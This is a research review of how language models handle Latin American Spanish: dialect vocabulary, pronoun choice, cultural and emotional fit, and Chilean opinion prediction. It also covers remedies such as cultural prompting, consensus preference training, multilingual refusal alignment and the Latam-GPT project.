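*La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spanish has more than 600 million speakers and is the predominant language of 21 countries. These countries share most of their grammar and spelling, but differ in everyday vocabulary and in how people sound friendly. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (2026) lists eight major dialects: Castilian, Mexican, Central American, Caribbean, Paraguayan, Chilean, Andean and Rioplatense (spoken in Argentina and Uruguay). A test that gives a model one score for "Spanish" may cover only one or two of these dialects.

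### One sentence of comfort in three cities

English has one word for "you," but Spanish speakers have to choose between *tú*, *vos* and *usted*, and the verb changes with the choice. Here is how someone might tell a close friend "I'm here with you. Tell me what you need."

| City | Sentence | What the choice signals |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | *Aquí estoy contigo. Cuéntame qué necesitas.* | *Tú*: closeness between equals |
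| Buenos Aires | *Acá estoy con vos. Contame qué necesitás.* | *Vos*: the same closeness, where *tú* would sound foreign |
| Bogotá | *Aquí estoy con usted. Cuénteme qué necesita.* | *Usted*: often closeness too, because many people there use it with friends and family |

In Mexico City, the Bogotá sentence would sound respectful or distant, and a friend who suddenly switched to *usted* might seem offended. In Chile, friends often say *tú* but give the verb a local ending, as in *necesitái*, and the pronoun *vos* can sound rude. A reply in Argentine Spanish, which uses *vos*, could therefore sound rude to a Chilean as well as foreign.

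Preference tuning in English can't teach a model to make choices specific to Spanish, such as between *tú* and *usted*, because raters who compare English replies never see them. The model must pick these up from its Spanish training text, any Spanish examples the developer used in post-training, or the user's message.

### Which country's words the models know

Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, tested ten models on a database of 934 concepts and 9,057 words, in which local linguists have marked the words people mainly use in each country. For example, people in Spain mainly say *coche* for "car," while Argentines use *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*.

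In the yes-or-no part of the test, each model had to judge whether someone from a given country would typically use a given word. Eight of the ten models scored highest for Spain. On average, Colombia and Mexico came next, while Chile and Equatorial Guinea came last. These scores partly reflect how readily a model answers yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 1.5% of the words that were common, though it was right 86% of the time when it accepted one.

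In the other part, the model chose all the words a person from the country would use from a list. If A is the correct set and B is the model's set, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Kawasaki then corrected for overlap that would occur by chance:

J_adj = (J − E[J]) / (1 − E[J])

The list for "car" has six words, three of which are correct for Argentina. If a model picks *auto* and *carro*, one of its two choices is right and J is 1/4. Two random picks would also score about 1/4 on average, so the adjusted score is 0. If it picks *auto* and *automóvil*, J is 2/3 and the adjusted score is about 0.56.

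Spain again came first for nine of the ten models, with an average of 0.380, and Argentina was second at 0.329. Chile came last for every model, with scores from 0.125 to 0.152. Always picking the first few words on the list would have averaged 0.137 across all the countries, so the models did hardly better than that on Chile.

Equatorial Guinea came third in this part but last on the yes-or-no questions. A country's rank depends a good deal on how the question is asked, although Chile did badly both ways. Scores on the word lists were more closely associated with how much a country's vocabulary differs from Spain's than with how much digital text the country produces. Models may fall back on Spain's vocabulary when they are unsure. If so, more text from Chile might help less than text that identifies which words are Chilean.

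GPT-4o had the best overall score on the word lists, at 0.346. Most of the other models were small or inexpensive, so today's leading models may well do better. The test measured what the models could report about each country's usage, and a model that recognizes a Chilean word may not use it when replying to a Chilean.

### Chilean Spanish and Argentine habits

In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, Mayor-Rocher, del Pozo Huerta and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on seven varieties of Spanish, with 20 multiple-choice questions on grammar and 10 on vocabulary for each variety. The preprint, *It's the same but not the same* (2025), breaks down the Chilean results. The table shows seven of the nine models.

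| Model | Correct answers out of 30 | Grammar questions missed | Vocabulary questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 | 35% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18 | 30% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 30% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 15 | 35% | 80% |
| Occiglot 7B | 15 | 40% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 40% | 80% |

Five of these seven models missed most of the vocabulary questions, but only one got fewer than half of all the questions right. The vocabulary questions included an informal word for a friend (*weón*) and the tube for sipping a drink (*bombilla*, which in Spain means a light bulb). GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, missed only one of them, so models could learn Chilean words by then. But GPT-4o still scored lowest on Chile in Kawasaki's much longer word lists, which suggests that ten questions are too few to show how well a model knows a country's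 vocabulary.

A model that hasn't learned the Chilean form might well use an Argentine one. Kawasaki cites a study by Mayor-Rocher and colleagues in which models distinguished the Spanish of Spain and of the River Plate region, which includes Buenos Aires, better than other varieties. Argentines also use *vos* in newspapers, advertising and books, whereas Chileans use endings like *necesitái* mostly in speech and informal messages. A model producing informal South American Spanish would therefore have many more Argentine examples to draw on than Chilean ones.

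Research on Portuguese suggests that models can drift further into another country's usage as a conversation goes on. *P3B3* (2026) tested whether models keep to European Portuguese when told to use it. Those that started well generally stayed consistent over the first three turns, but weaker ones tended to slip into Brazilian usage, such as *ônibus* for "bus." If the same happens in Spanish, a test of single replies would overestimate how well a model keeps to Chilean Spanish in a long conversation.

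In *Beliefs and attitudes of speakers from madrid towards the chilean linguistic variety*, 144 people from Madrid also had difficulty identifying a Chilean accent, though they didn't think badly of it. Chileans are a better standard for judging a model's Chilean Spanish. For a 2025 University of Chile thesis, *Adaptación de LLM-as-a-Judge*, native speakers checked semi-automatically generated test material, and 87% of it passed. The thesis then compared native speakers' judgments of models' answers with an AI judge's.

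### What "good at Spanish" leaves out

*La Leaderboard*, launched in September 2024, is a public ranking of models in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The paper gives results for 50 models on 66 datasets, only 22 of them in Spanish. Those 22 include material from Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, but Grandury and colleagues estimate that less than 25% of the Spanish datasets, which would be five at most, come from Latin America. The region has the great majority of the world's Spanish speakers.

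An average over such datasets can hide poor performance on Latin American material. Suppose one model scores 80 on 17 Spanish datasets from elsewhere and 50 on five from Latin America, for an average of 73.2. Another model scores 84 and 40, for an average of 74.0. The second model ranks higher, although it does ten points worse on the Latin American datasets.

Even a Latin American dataset doesn't necessarily test anything specific to Latin America. Several of the leaderboard's Spanish tasks cover mathematics, paraphrasing or logical inference, where the right answer doesn't depend on the country. Across the leaderboard's four languages, 38% of the datasets are human translations of English tests, and another 7% are machine translations that people corrected. But Grandury and colleagues require a native speaker to write or check each dataset, and their list of donated datasets awaiting evaluation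 includes one based on the PAES, Chile's university entrance exam.

Standard translation tests are poor at detecting regional differences. *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (2026) describes versions of a translation model for Castilian and for Latin American Spanish. The two versions scored 53.4 and 53.5 on FLORES-200, a common test that compares a model's translations with human ones. Only 0.8% of the sentences in the Spanish human translations contain vocabulary specific to Latin America, and 0.2% contain vocabulary specific to Spain, so a model could use the wrong region's words throughout and its score would barely drop.

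That project also treats Latin America as a single variety, which leaves many questions open for a user in Buenos Aires or Bogotá. In a 2026 article, Tena-Arceo examined how DeepL, Google Translate and ChatGPT translated English reports on trends in technology, clothing and food, and concluded that offering only one Spanish version makes a text harder to understand and less effective.

Results are more favorable on tests written around Latin American culture. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) reports that every model did better on questions about Spain than on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. The gap was small for Mistral Large, which, in Spanish, answered 87.6% of the questions about Spain correctly and 85.4% of those about Latin America.

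When the researchers machine-translated the Latin American questions into English, Mistral Large's score fell to 81.8%. The other models also did better in the local language. These results are evidence against the explanation Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed for the results of the emotion study, that models have better information about Latin America in English. They don't refute it, because translation may have garbled some questions, and knowing a country's food and fictional characters is different from knowing how much anger people there show. CHOCLO, the test that *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* uses to assess the regional model Latam-GPT, has the same limit, because its 104,847 questions are about food, traditions, public figures and the like.

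### Fifty-four questions and a keyword count

Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025), in *Advancing Equitable AI*, tried to measure something closer to a Latin American point of view. They collected 535 questions from 13 Reddit forums about the region and chose 54, including one about how corruption affects Latin American societies. Twelve Latin Americans aged 18 to 35, nine of them men, wrote answers, which the team combined into two sets. Six models then answered the same questions.

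The score for "cultural expressiveness" was

CE = 0.3K + 0.3(1 − ΔS) + 0.4M

K is the frequency of Latin American keywords, ΔS is the difference in sentiment between the model's answers and the people's, and M is the similarity in meaning between the two sets of answers. The team chose these weights to match human judgments on only ten questions.

Rewarding keywords is hard to justify, because the Latin Americans used very few of them. Their two sets of answers scored 0.062 and 0.021 for keywords, while ChatGPT scored 0.292. Someone explaining corruption on Reddit doesn't need to keep mentioning Latin America. Mora-Reyes and colleagues call the models' keyword use superficial, but their formula rewards it.

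Sentiment is more informative but also easy to misread. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical human answer was strongly negative (−0.851 in one set and −0.963 in the other), while ChatGPT's was almost as positive as possible, at 0.998. This fits the suspicion that post-training makes models too cheerful. But a model can match the sentiment of human answers without understanding the subject. BLOOM's answers didn't differ significantly from people's in sentiment, yet it failed to answer nine questions, and its output wrongly placed the United States in Latin America and expressed pleasure about it.

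The published totals are also hard to reproduce. Mora-Reyes and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the 54 questions and the human answers, and report that its score rose from 0.49 to 0.70. But the formula yields about 0.39 with the values they give for its keywords, sentiment and similarity, and even a perfect keyword score would raise that only to 0.64. If they tested the model on the same questions, the higher score may only mean that it had learned those answers.

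Four of the six models had only about seven billion parameters, and BLOOM dates from 2022, so the results provide little basis for ranking current assistants on Latin American culture. The difference in tone is still worth retesting with newer models and more than twelve people.

### Whose opinions the models predict in Chile

A model that handles Chilean Spanish well might still represent some groups of Chileans better than others. El Mostrador's *Sesgos en la inteligencia artificial* (July 2026) describes a comparison of models' performance in Chile and the United States, and reports differences in how they represented women, older adults, religious people and people with less education. El Ciudadano's *Estudio evidenció que modelos de IA tienen menor precisión* (2026) reports that the models predicted public opinion less accurately in Chile than in the United States, and names Andrés Abeliuk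 and Vanessa Gaete as the researchers.

The research appears to be *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025). ChatGPT, Llama-13B and other models predicted people's past presidential votes and their views on abortion, and did both better for Americans. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how predictable each country's data were, and they attribute it to training text that centers on the United States.

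The models predicted the distribution of a group's answers better than they predicted individuals' answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a proposal, and a model predicts 60 supporters but picks them at random. The distribution is exactly right, but on average the model is right about only 52 of the 100 people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). An assistant talks to one person at a time, so accurate predictions about groups may be of little use to a Chilean whose views are unusual for their age or religion.

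The groups in El Mostrador's list also overlap, since older Chileans tend to have less schooling and to be more religious. *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025) examined GPT-4o mini's predictions for 16 Chilean survey questions in eight groups, each defined by area (urban or rural), gender or age. Because each group is defined by a single characteristic, the results can't show how well the model predicts the answers of, say, rural women over 60. The paper also found that some models predicted Chileans' answers to certain questions well, scoring above 0.9 out of 1, particularly on questions about trust in institutions such as the police.

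For the emotion study, age is the most troublesome of these gaps, because the Chileans in its survey were mostly young.

### Mexico and Chile as stand-ins for the region

The emotion study covered only Mexico and Chile, and in most of Mexico people say *tú* to their friends. Its results can't show how a model handles everyday *vos* in Buenos Aires or affectionate *usted* in Bogotá. Robles and colleagues' bias test was written mostly in Bogotá, so it has a different local slant.

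Countries whose Spanish differs in vocabulary can still have similar emotional norms. In Salvador and colleagues' survey, Colombians leaned towards closeness and friendliness much as Mexicans and Chileans did. People across much of the region may want a similar amount of warmth from an assistant but expect it to use different words.

Mexico and Chile make a useful contrast because models did much better on Mexican vocabulary than on Chilean vocabulary in Kawasaki's yes-or-no questions. If English prompts worked better in the emotion study because the models' knowledge of a country is weak in Spanish, English should have helped the Chilean persona more than the Mexican one. If Spanish only changed how the models used the rating scale, English should have helped both about equally. Bhattacharyya and colleagues could check this by scoring the two countries separately in the answers they already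 have.

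## Ways to narrow the gap

The easiest way to make an assistant suit Mexican users better is to tell it that the user is Mexican. Retraining an existing model takes more work, and building a new one for the region takes years. Developers and researchers have tried all three, but mostly for purposes other than matching how Latin Americans express emotion.

### Naming the user's country

A developer can name the country in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, call this cultural prompting. They gave eight models Hofstede's 24-question values survey, first with no country named and then with prompts for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Each model completed the survey 50 times per condition. They measured fit by the total distance between a model's six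 scores and a country's, the same measure used in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*.

Naming the country reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. (The paper reports 30.87%, which is the drop divided by the new total.) GPT-4.1's total fell less than 4%.

The results also varied by country. Across the eight models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When prompted for France, every model was closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was 209 points from France and 60 from the United States. A shortage of text about France is unlikely to explain this result.

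Only Llama 3.1 got worse overall. Its distance from France rose from 82 points with no country named to 189 when France was named. The answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 changed the most from country to country, and Luther and Brown concluded that they had "moved too far." An assistant that reacted this way to "Mexico" might be too warm.

The test included no Latin American countries, and the survey covers work, authority and free time rather than emotions. One or two questions accounted for most of the variation in each score, so the distances are less precise than they look.

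A developer can also let a program choose a prompt's wording. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) started with the prompt "You are a citizen of X" and ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride. A language model then proposed other instructions, and a program kept those that brought the answers closest to people's. On five open-weight models, the chosen prompts beat the handwritten one in most settings. A prompt selected this way could do well on the ten survey questions without improving the advice a user receives.

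The emotion study gives a more direct reason for doubt. Its prompts already named the country, yet in Spanish four of the six models failed to make the Latin American personas more expressive than the American one.

### The risk of stereotyping

A country label can lead the model to treat the user as an average citizen. But Mexicans' ratings in the human survey were spread over almost the whole scale, so nationality alone does not reliably predict how much pride or anger a particular Mexican would show.

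Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that class, region, Indigenous identity, generation and migration all affect how people within a country express emotion, and they don't offer their results as a template for how AI should behave. They also warn that a support tool that is too ready to express closeness could seem intrusive to someone who expects more reserve.

A developer could reduce this risk by using a user's country mainly for things that depend on it, such as helplines, laws and vocabulary. The user's messages are probably a better guide to tone. If the imaginary woman in Guadalajara writes three dry sentences about her brother, a very affectionate reply may be wrong for her, even if most Mexicans would prefer one.

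### Thinking in English and replying in Spanish

Because English prompts improved the emotion scores, a developer might have the model work out its answer in English, hidden from the user, and then reply in Spanish. This would be simple for the questionnaire because its answers are numbers, which need no translation. The English results therefore already show roughly how much a service would gain by translating each question into English first.

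A consoling message is harder to draft in English because it has to be translated back into Spanish. The English draft doesn't show whether to use *tú*, *vos* or *usted*, and a user's *vergüenza* may become "shame" when she meant embarrassment. But Won and Hu found that models gave more practical guidance when they answered Romance-language questions in English, which is a reason to try drafting in English.

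The closest test is a side experiment in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026). The researchers translated prompts in 12 European languages into English and translated the answers back. The 50 prompts per language asked the models to rephrase something, give an opinion or write a polite request. Another model graded the answers for fluency and correctness.

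With the small Llama 3.1 8B, translating through English improved the answers in lower-resource languages such as Latvian and Slovenian. It slightly lowered the grades in the high-resource group, which includes Spanish, and it did little for the larger 70B model. A model that already writes good Spanish seems to gain little fluency from going through English. The grades didn't cover warmth or cultural fit, which matter most here. Mexicans and Chileans could test these by comparing direct Spanish replies with ones that had passed through English, without knowing which were which.

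### Training a model on its own consensus

Preference tuning changes the model itself, so the user doesn't have to state a country and the developer doesn't have to find the right prompt. The method that Resck and colleagues propose needs no human raters, because the model's answers in other languages take their place. It works as follows:

1. The researchers took multiple-choice questions about everyday life and removed any mention of a country, so that "What is the most popular sport in Mexico?" became "What is the most popular sport?"
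2. The model answered each question in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian.
3. The answer that the most languages chose became the consensus, provided that at least two languages chose it and no other answer tied with it. Invalid answers didn't count.
4. In every language, the consensus became the preferred answer. If a language had chosen something else, that choice became the rejected answer. Otherwise, the researchers picked one of the remaining options at random.
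5. They discarded some questions so that the corrections were spread more evenly over the languages, then trained the model on the pairs, with all eight versions of a question together.

Suppose a model answers a question with football in four languages, baseball in two and basketball in one, and gives an invalid answer in another. Football is the consensus, and training pushes the model towards it in the three languages where it answered baseball or basketball. If the answers split three, three and two, there is no consensus and the question is dropped.

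The training uses direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. It applies the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, but replaces the reward model's score with

r = β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, p_old is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant set to 0.1. An answer's score rises as the model becomes more likely to give it. Training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

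To measure consistency, Resck and colleagues adapted a standard statistic for agreement between raters, treating each language as a rater:

κ_S = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of language pairs that give the same answer, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. If the model gives one answer in six of the eight languages and another in the remaining two, 16 of the 28 pairs agree, so P_o is 0.57. With four options and a P_e of 0.25, κ_S is about 0.43. Each invalid answer counts as its own category, so two invalid answers don't count as agreeing.

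The table shows results before and after training. Persona adherence is the percentage of answers that matched the persona's country when the prompt included a persona. Cultural knowledge is the percentage of correct answers about the eight countries linked to the training languages.

| Model | Consistency | Persona adherence | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 42.4 → 43.2 | 62.7 → 62.4 |
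| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 49.9 → 43.1 | 69.8 → 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 58.4 → 55.9 | 72.7 → 71.1 |

Consistency improved modestly in all three models. Gemma gave the same answer in two languages about 74% of the time, up from 69%. The gain carried over to questions without answer options, but Gemma reached only 0.283 on those.

Llama became more consistent, but it followed the stated persona less often and its cultural knowledge score fell by nearly eight points. A softer version of the method recovered about three quarters of the lost persona adherence. This version adds up each option's probability across languages, gives more weight to languages in which the model is confident, and skips cases where the top options are nearly tied.

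Simply telling the model to answer as a person from a given country raised consistency much less, by 0.015 for Qwen and Llama and 0.037 for Gemma. In Gemma, the Mexican persona was the least consistent of the eight both before training (0.593) and after (0.638).

### Whether the consensus would make Spanish answers American

Training on consensus answers did not cause a general shift towards American answers in these models, although the consensus answers leaned towards the United States. Of the answers that Gemma learned to prefer, 17.3% matched the United States, compared with 13.6% of its original answers on the test questions. After training, 12.4% of Gemma's answers matched the United States. The American share rose by about one percentage point in Qwen and by less in Llama, and the Mexican share rose slightly in all three models.

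However, these figures appear to pool the eight languages, so they can't show what happened in Spanish. The share of Mexican answers could have fallen in Spanish and risen in Greek or Korean without changing the total. Resck and colleagues found that models tend to give the answer associated with the prompt language's typical country, which for Spanish was Mexico. The method makes a fall in Spanish and a rise elsewhere fairly likely, because each language gets one vote in eight and a Mexican answer given only in Spanish is outvoted.

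If a user has said she is Mexican, the persona may make up for this, but a user who only writes in Spanish could lose an adaptation that suited her. Resck and colleagues call for consistency only where the persona is explicit. They advise developers to check which countries' answers a model gives before releasing it. For Latin America, that check should cover Spanish separately.

The method would also need changes before it could correct emotional norms. With only Spanish and English, every disagreement is a one-to-one tie, so the method would never make a correction. With more languages, Korean or Persian would help determine how much warmth the model expects a Mexican to show. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since all six models in the emotion study made the same mistake about Americans.

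Where a survey exists, a developer could use people's ratings as the preferred answers instead of the model's consensus. For whole replies, raters in Mexico and Chile could choose the preferred ones. This would cost more, but Zhang and colleagues found that culturally better reward models produce culturally better assistants, which suggests it could work.

### Carrying refusals over from English

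Developers who want Spanish refusals to match English ones have a clearer target, because for most harmful requests the right answer is the same in both languages. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, change a model's weights directly, without any further training. They first find the safety neurons, which respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. Then they calculate a change to those neurons' weights, ΔW, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

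‖X_h ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_s ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_h represents harmful requests in the other language, and D is the difference between how the neurons currently respond to them and how they respond to similar requests in English. The first term therefore pulls the response towards the English one. X_s represents harmless requests, so the second term penalizes any effect on ordinary use. The third term keeps the change small, and γ and λ set the strength of each penalty. The researchers also restrict the change to a few independent directions, because a less restricted change could fit quirks of their small set of examples. A formula gives the best change in a single calculation.

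The tests covered models with up to seven billion parameters and used 313 harmful requests in eight languages, not including Spanish. In Qwen2.5 3B, the edit cut the number of unsafe replies from 64 to 4 in Chinese and from 157 to 112 in Bengali, but in the smallest Llama model, unsafe replies in Hebrew rose from 109 to 115. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by no more than about 2.5 points when the harmless examples were well chosen. With one poor selection, the smallest Llama model could solve almost no mathematics problems.

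Krasnodębska and colleagues used training data instead, including data in Spanish. They had models write harmful requests in 12 languages and paired each with a refusal and a harmful answer, always marking the refusal as preferred. To see what the training added, they started from versions of Llama 3.1 with the refusals removed. The table shows how often harmful requests in Spanish then succeeded.

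| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's original | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Refusals removed | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Trained on English only | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Trained on all 12 languages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on all except English | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The paper concludes that English data alone isn't enough, which is clearly right for some languages. After English-only training, 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian still succeeded against the 70B model. For Spanish, English data was nearly sufficient. In the 8B model it worked slightly better than Spanish data alone, with 0.4% of harmful requests succeeding compared with 0.8%. General knowledge in Spanish hardly changed.

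These near-perfect scores probably overstate the protection, because the same process generated the training and test requests. The attacks that Choi and colleagues wrote for Spain succeeded against leading models almost half the time. Both methods also need testing on harmless requests, since tests of mathematics and general knowledge don't show whether a model has started to refuse them.

Neither method is designed to affect how a model comforts someone. A message about a brother's failed exam is harmless, and weight editing penalizes any change in how the model handles harmless messages. The refusal data contains only harmful requests, so it never contrasts a warm consoling reply with a cold one. The score doesn't measure tone either. The safest model that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, almost always refused with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't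 help with that," whatever language the request was in. That counts as a perfect refusal, even though it would be a poor reply to a frightened user who had written in Spanish.

Using the same approach for emotional style would be a mistake, because it treats the English response as the target. That target makes sense for refusing to help with a poisoning, but for consoling a Mexican family it would build in English-language norms that may not fit.

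### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads Latam-GPT, the best-known attempt to build a model for the region. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* describes the model, launched in February 2026, as the first open-source language model trained on Latin American data. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, called it "strategic and urgent" for the region to take part in developing AI.

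About 60 institutions in 15 countries have contributed to the project, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026), and the training data includes more than 300 billion tokens of Spanish and Portuguese. The project's backers argue that Spanish makes up only about 4% of the data behind large models, and Portuguese about 2%. CENIA's head, Rodrigo Durán, argues that existing models are more often wrong about Latin America. Bove (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, reports that Durán doesn't see the project as competing with other initiatives.

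Any advantage Latam-GPT has would have to come from where its text originates and what it covers rather than from the amount, since MrBERT's training set contains 520 billion tokens of Spanish alone. Sixty institutions can supply documents that are hard to find on the web, but probably few of the private conversations in which relatives comfort each other.

Post-training also affects cultural fit. If CENIA adapted an existing model, or tuned its own on translated English examples, Latam-GPT could answer many questions about Chile correctly but still respond to upset people in an American way.

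Models built for a particular country or language have had mixed results elsewhere. Luther and Brown say earlier national models in Sweden and Japan had limited results, and in their own test DeepSeek's models were further from Chinese values than any of the others. The three models built for Spain in Choi and colleagues' test missed almost every cultural problem. But ALLaM, built for Arabic, was much better than most models at telling Arab countries apart, and a model for Latin America would need to distinguish between countries in the same way.

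There are also doubts about money and access. Microsoft has promised CENIA $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, a small sum for a project of this kind. The model's makers call it open, but TeleSemana notes that the agreement doesn't specify the terms on which others may use, modify or redistribute it. Computing power is scarce too. El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) reports that Mexico has only 2% of the region's identified GPUs, the chips that train and run these models. Giandana Gigena (2026) uses the launch to ask which steps the region should take first, in *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, written for the digital rights group Access Now.

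The CHOCLO test can show whether Latam-GPT knows more about the region, but not whether it would respond better to the woman in Guadalajara.

### What researchers have tried on Latin American emotions

Researchers have tested only changes to the prompt and the temperature setting as ways to improve models' fit with Latin American emotional norms. Naming the country seems to help little. In Belay and colleagues' benchmark, adding "You live in Mexico" to English questions raised GPT-4's match with the Mexican majority from 63% to 64%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 59% to 61%. The emotion study provides no comparison, because all its prompts named a country.

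Of the other changes that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried, only prompting in English raised all six scores. That result may partly reflect how the models use a rating scale in Spanish.

Nobody appears to have given the questionnaire to Latam-GPT or to a model before and after consensus training. Doing so would take few resources, since the Mexican and Chilean personas require 18,240 answers per model in Spanish and an American persona in Spanish would add 9,120. The results would show whether a remedy brings the models' ratings closer to people's, though Mexicans and Chileans would still have to judge the replies themselves.
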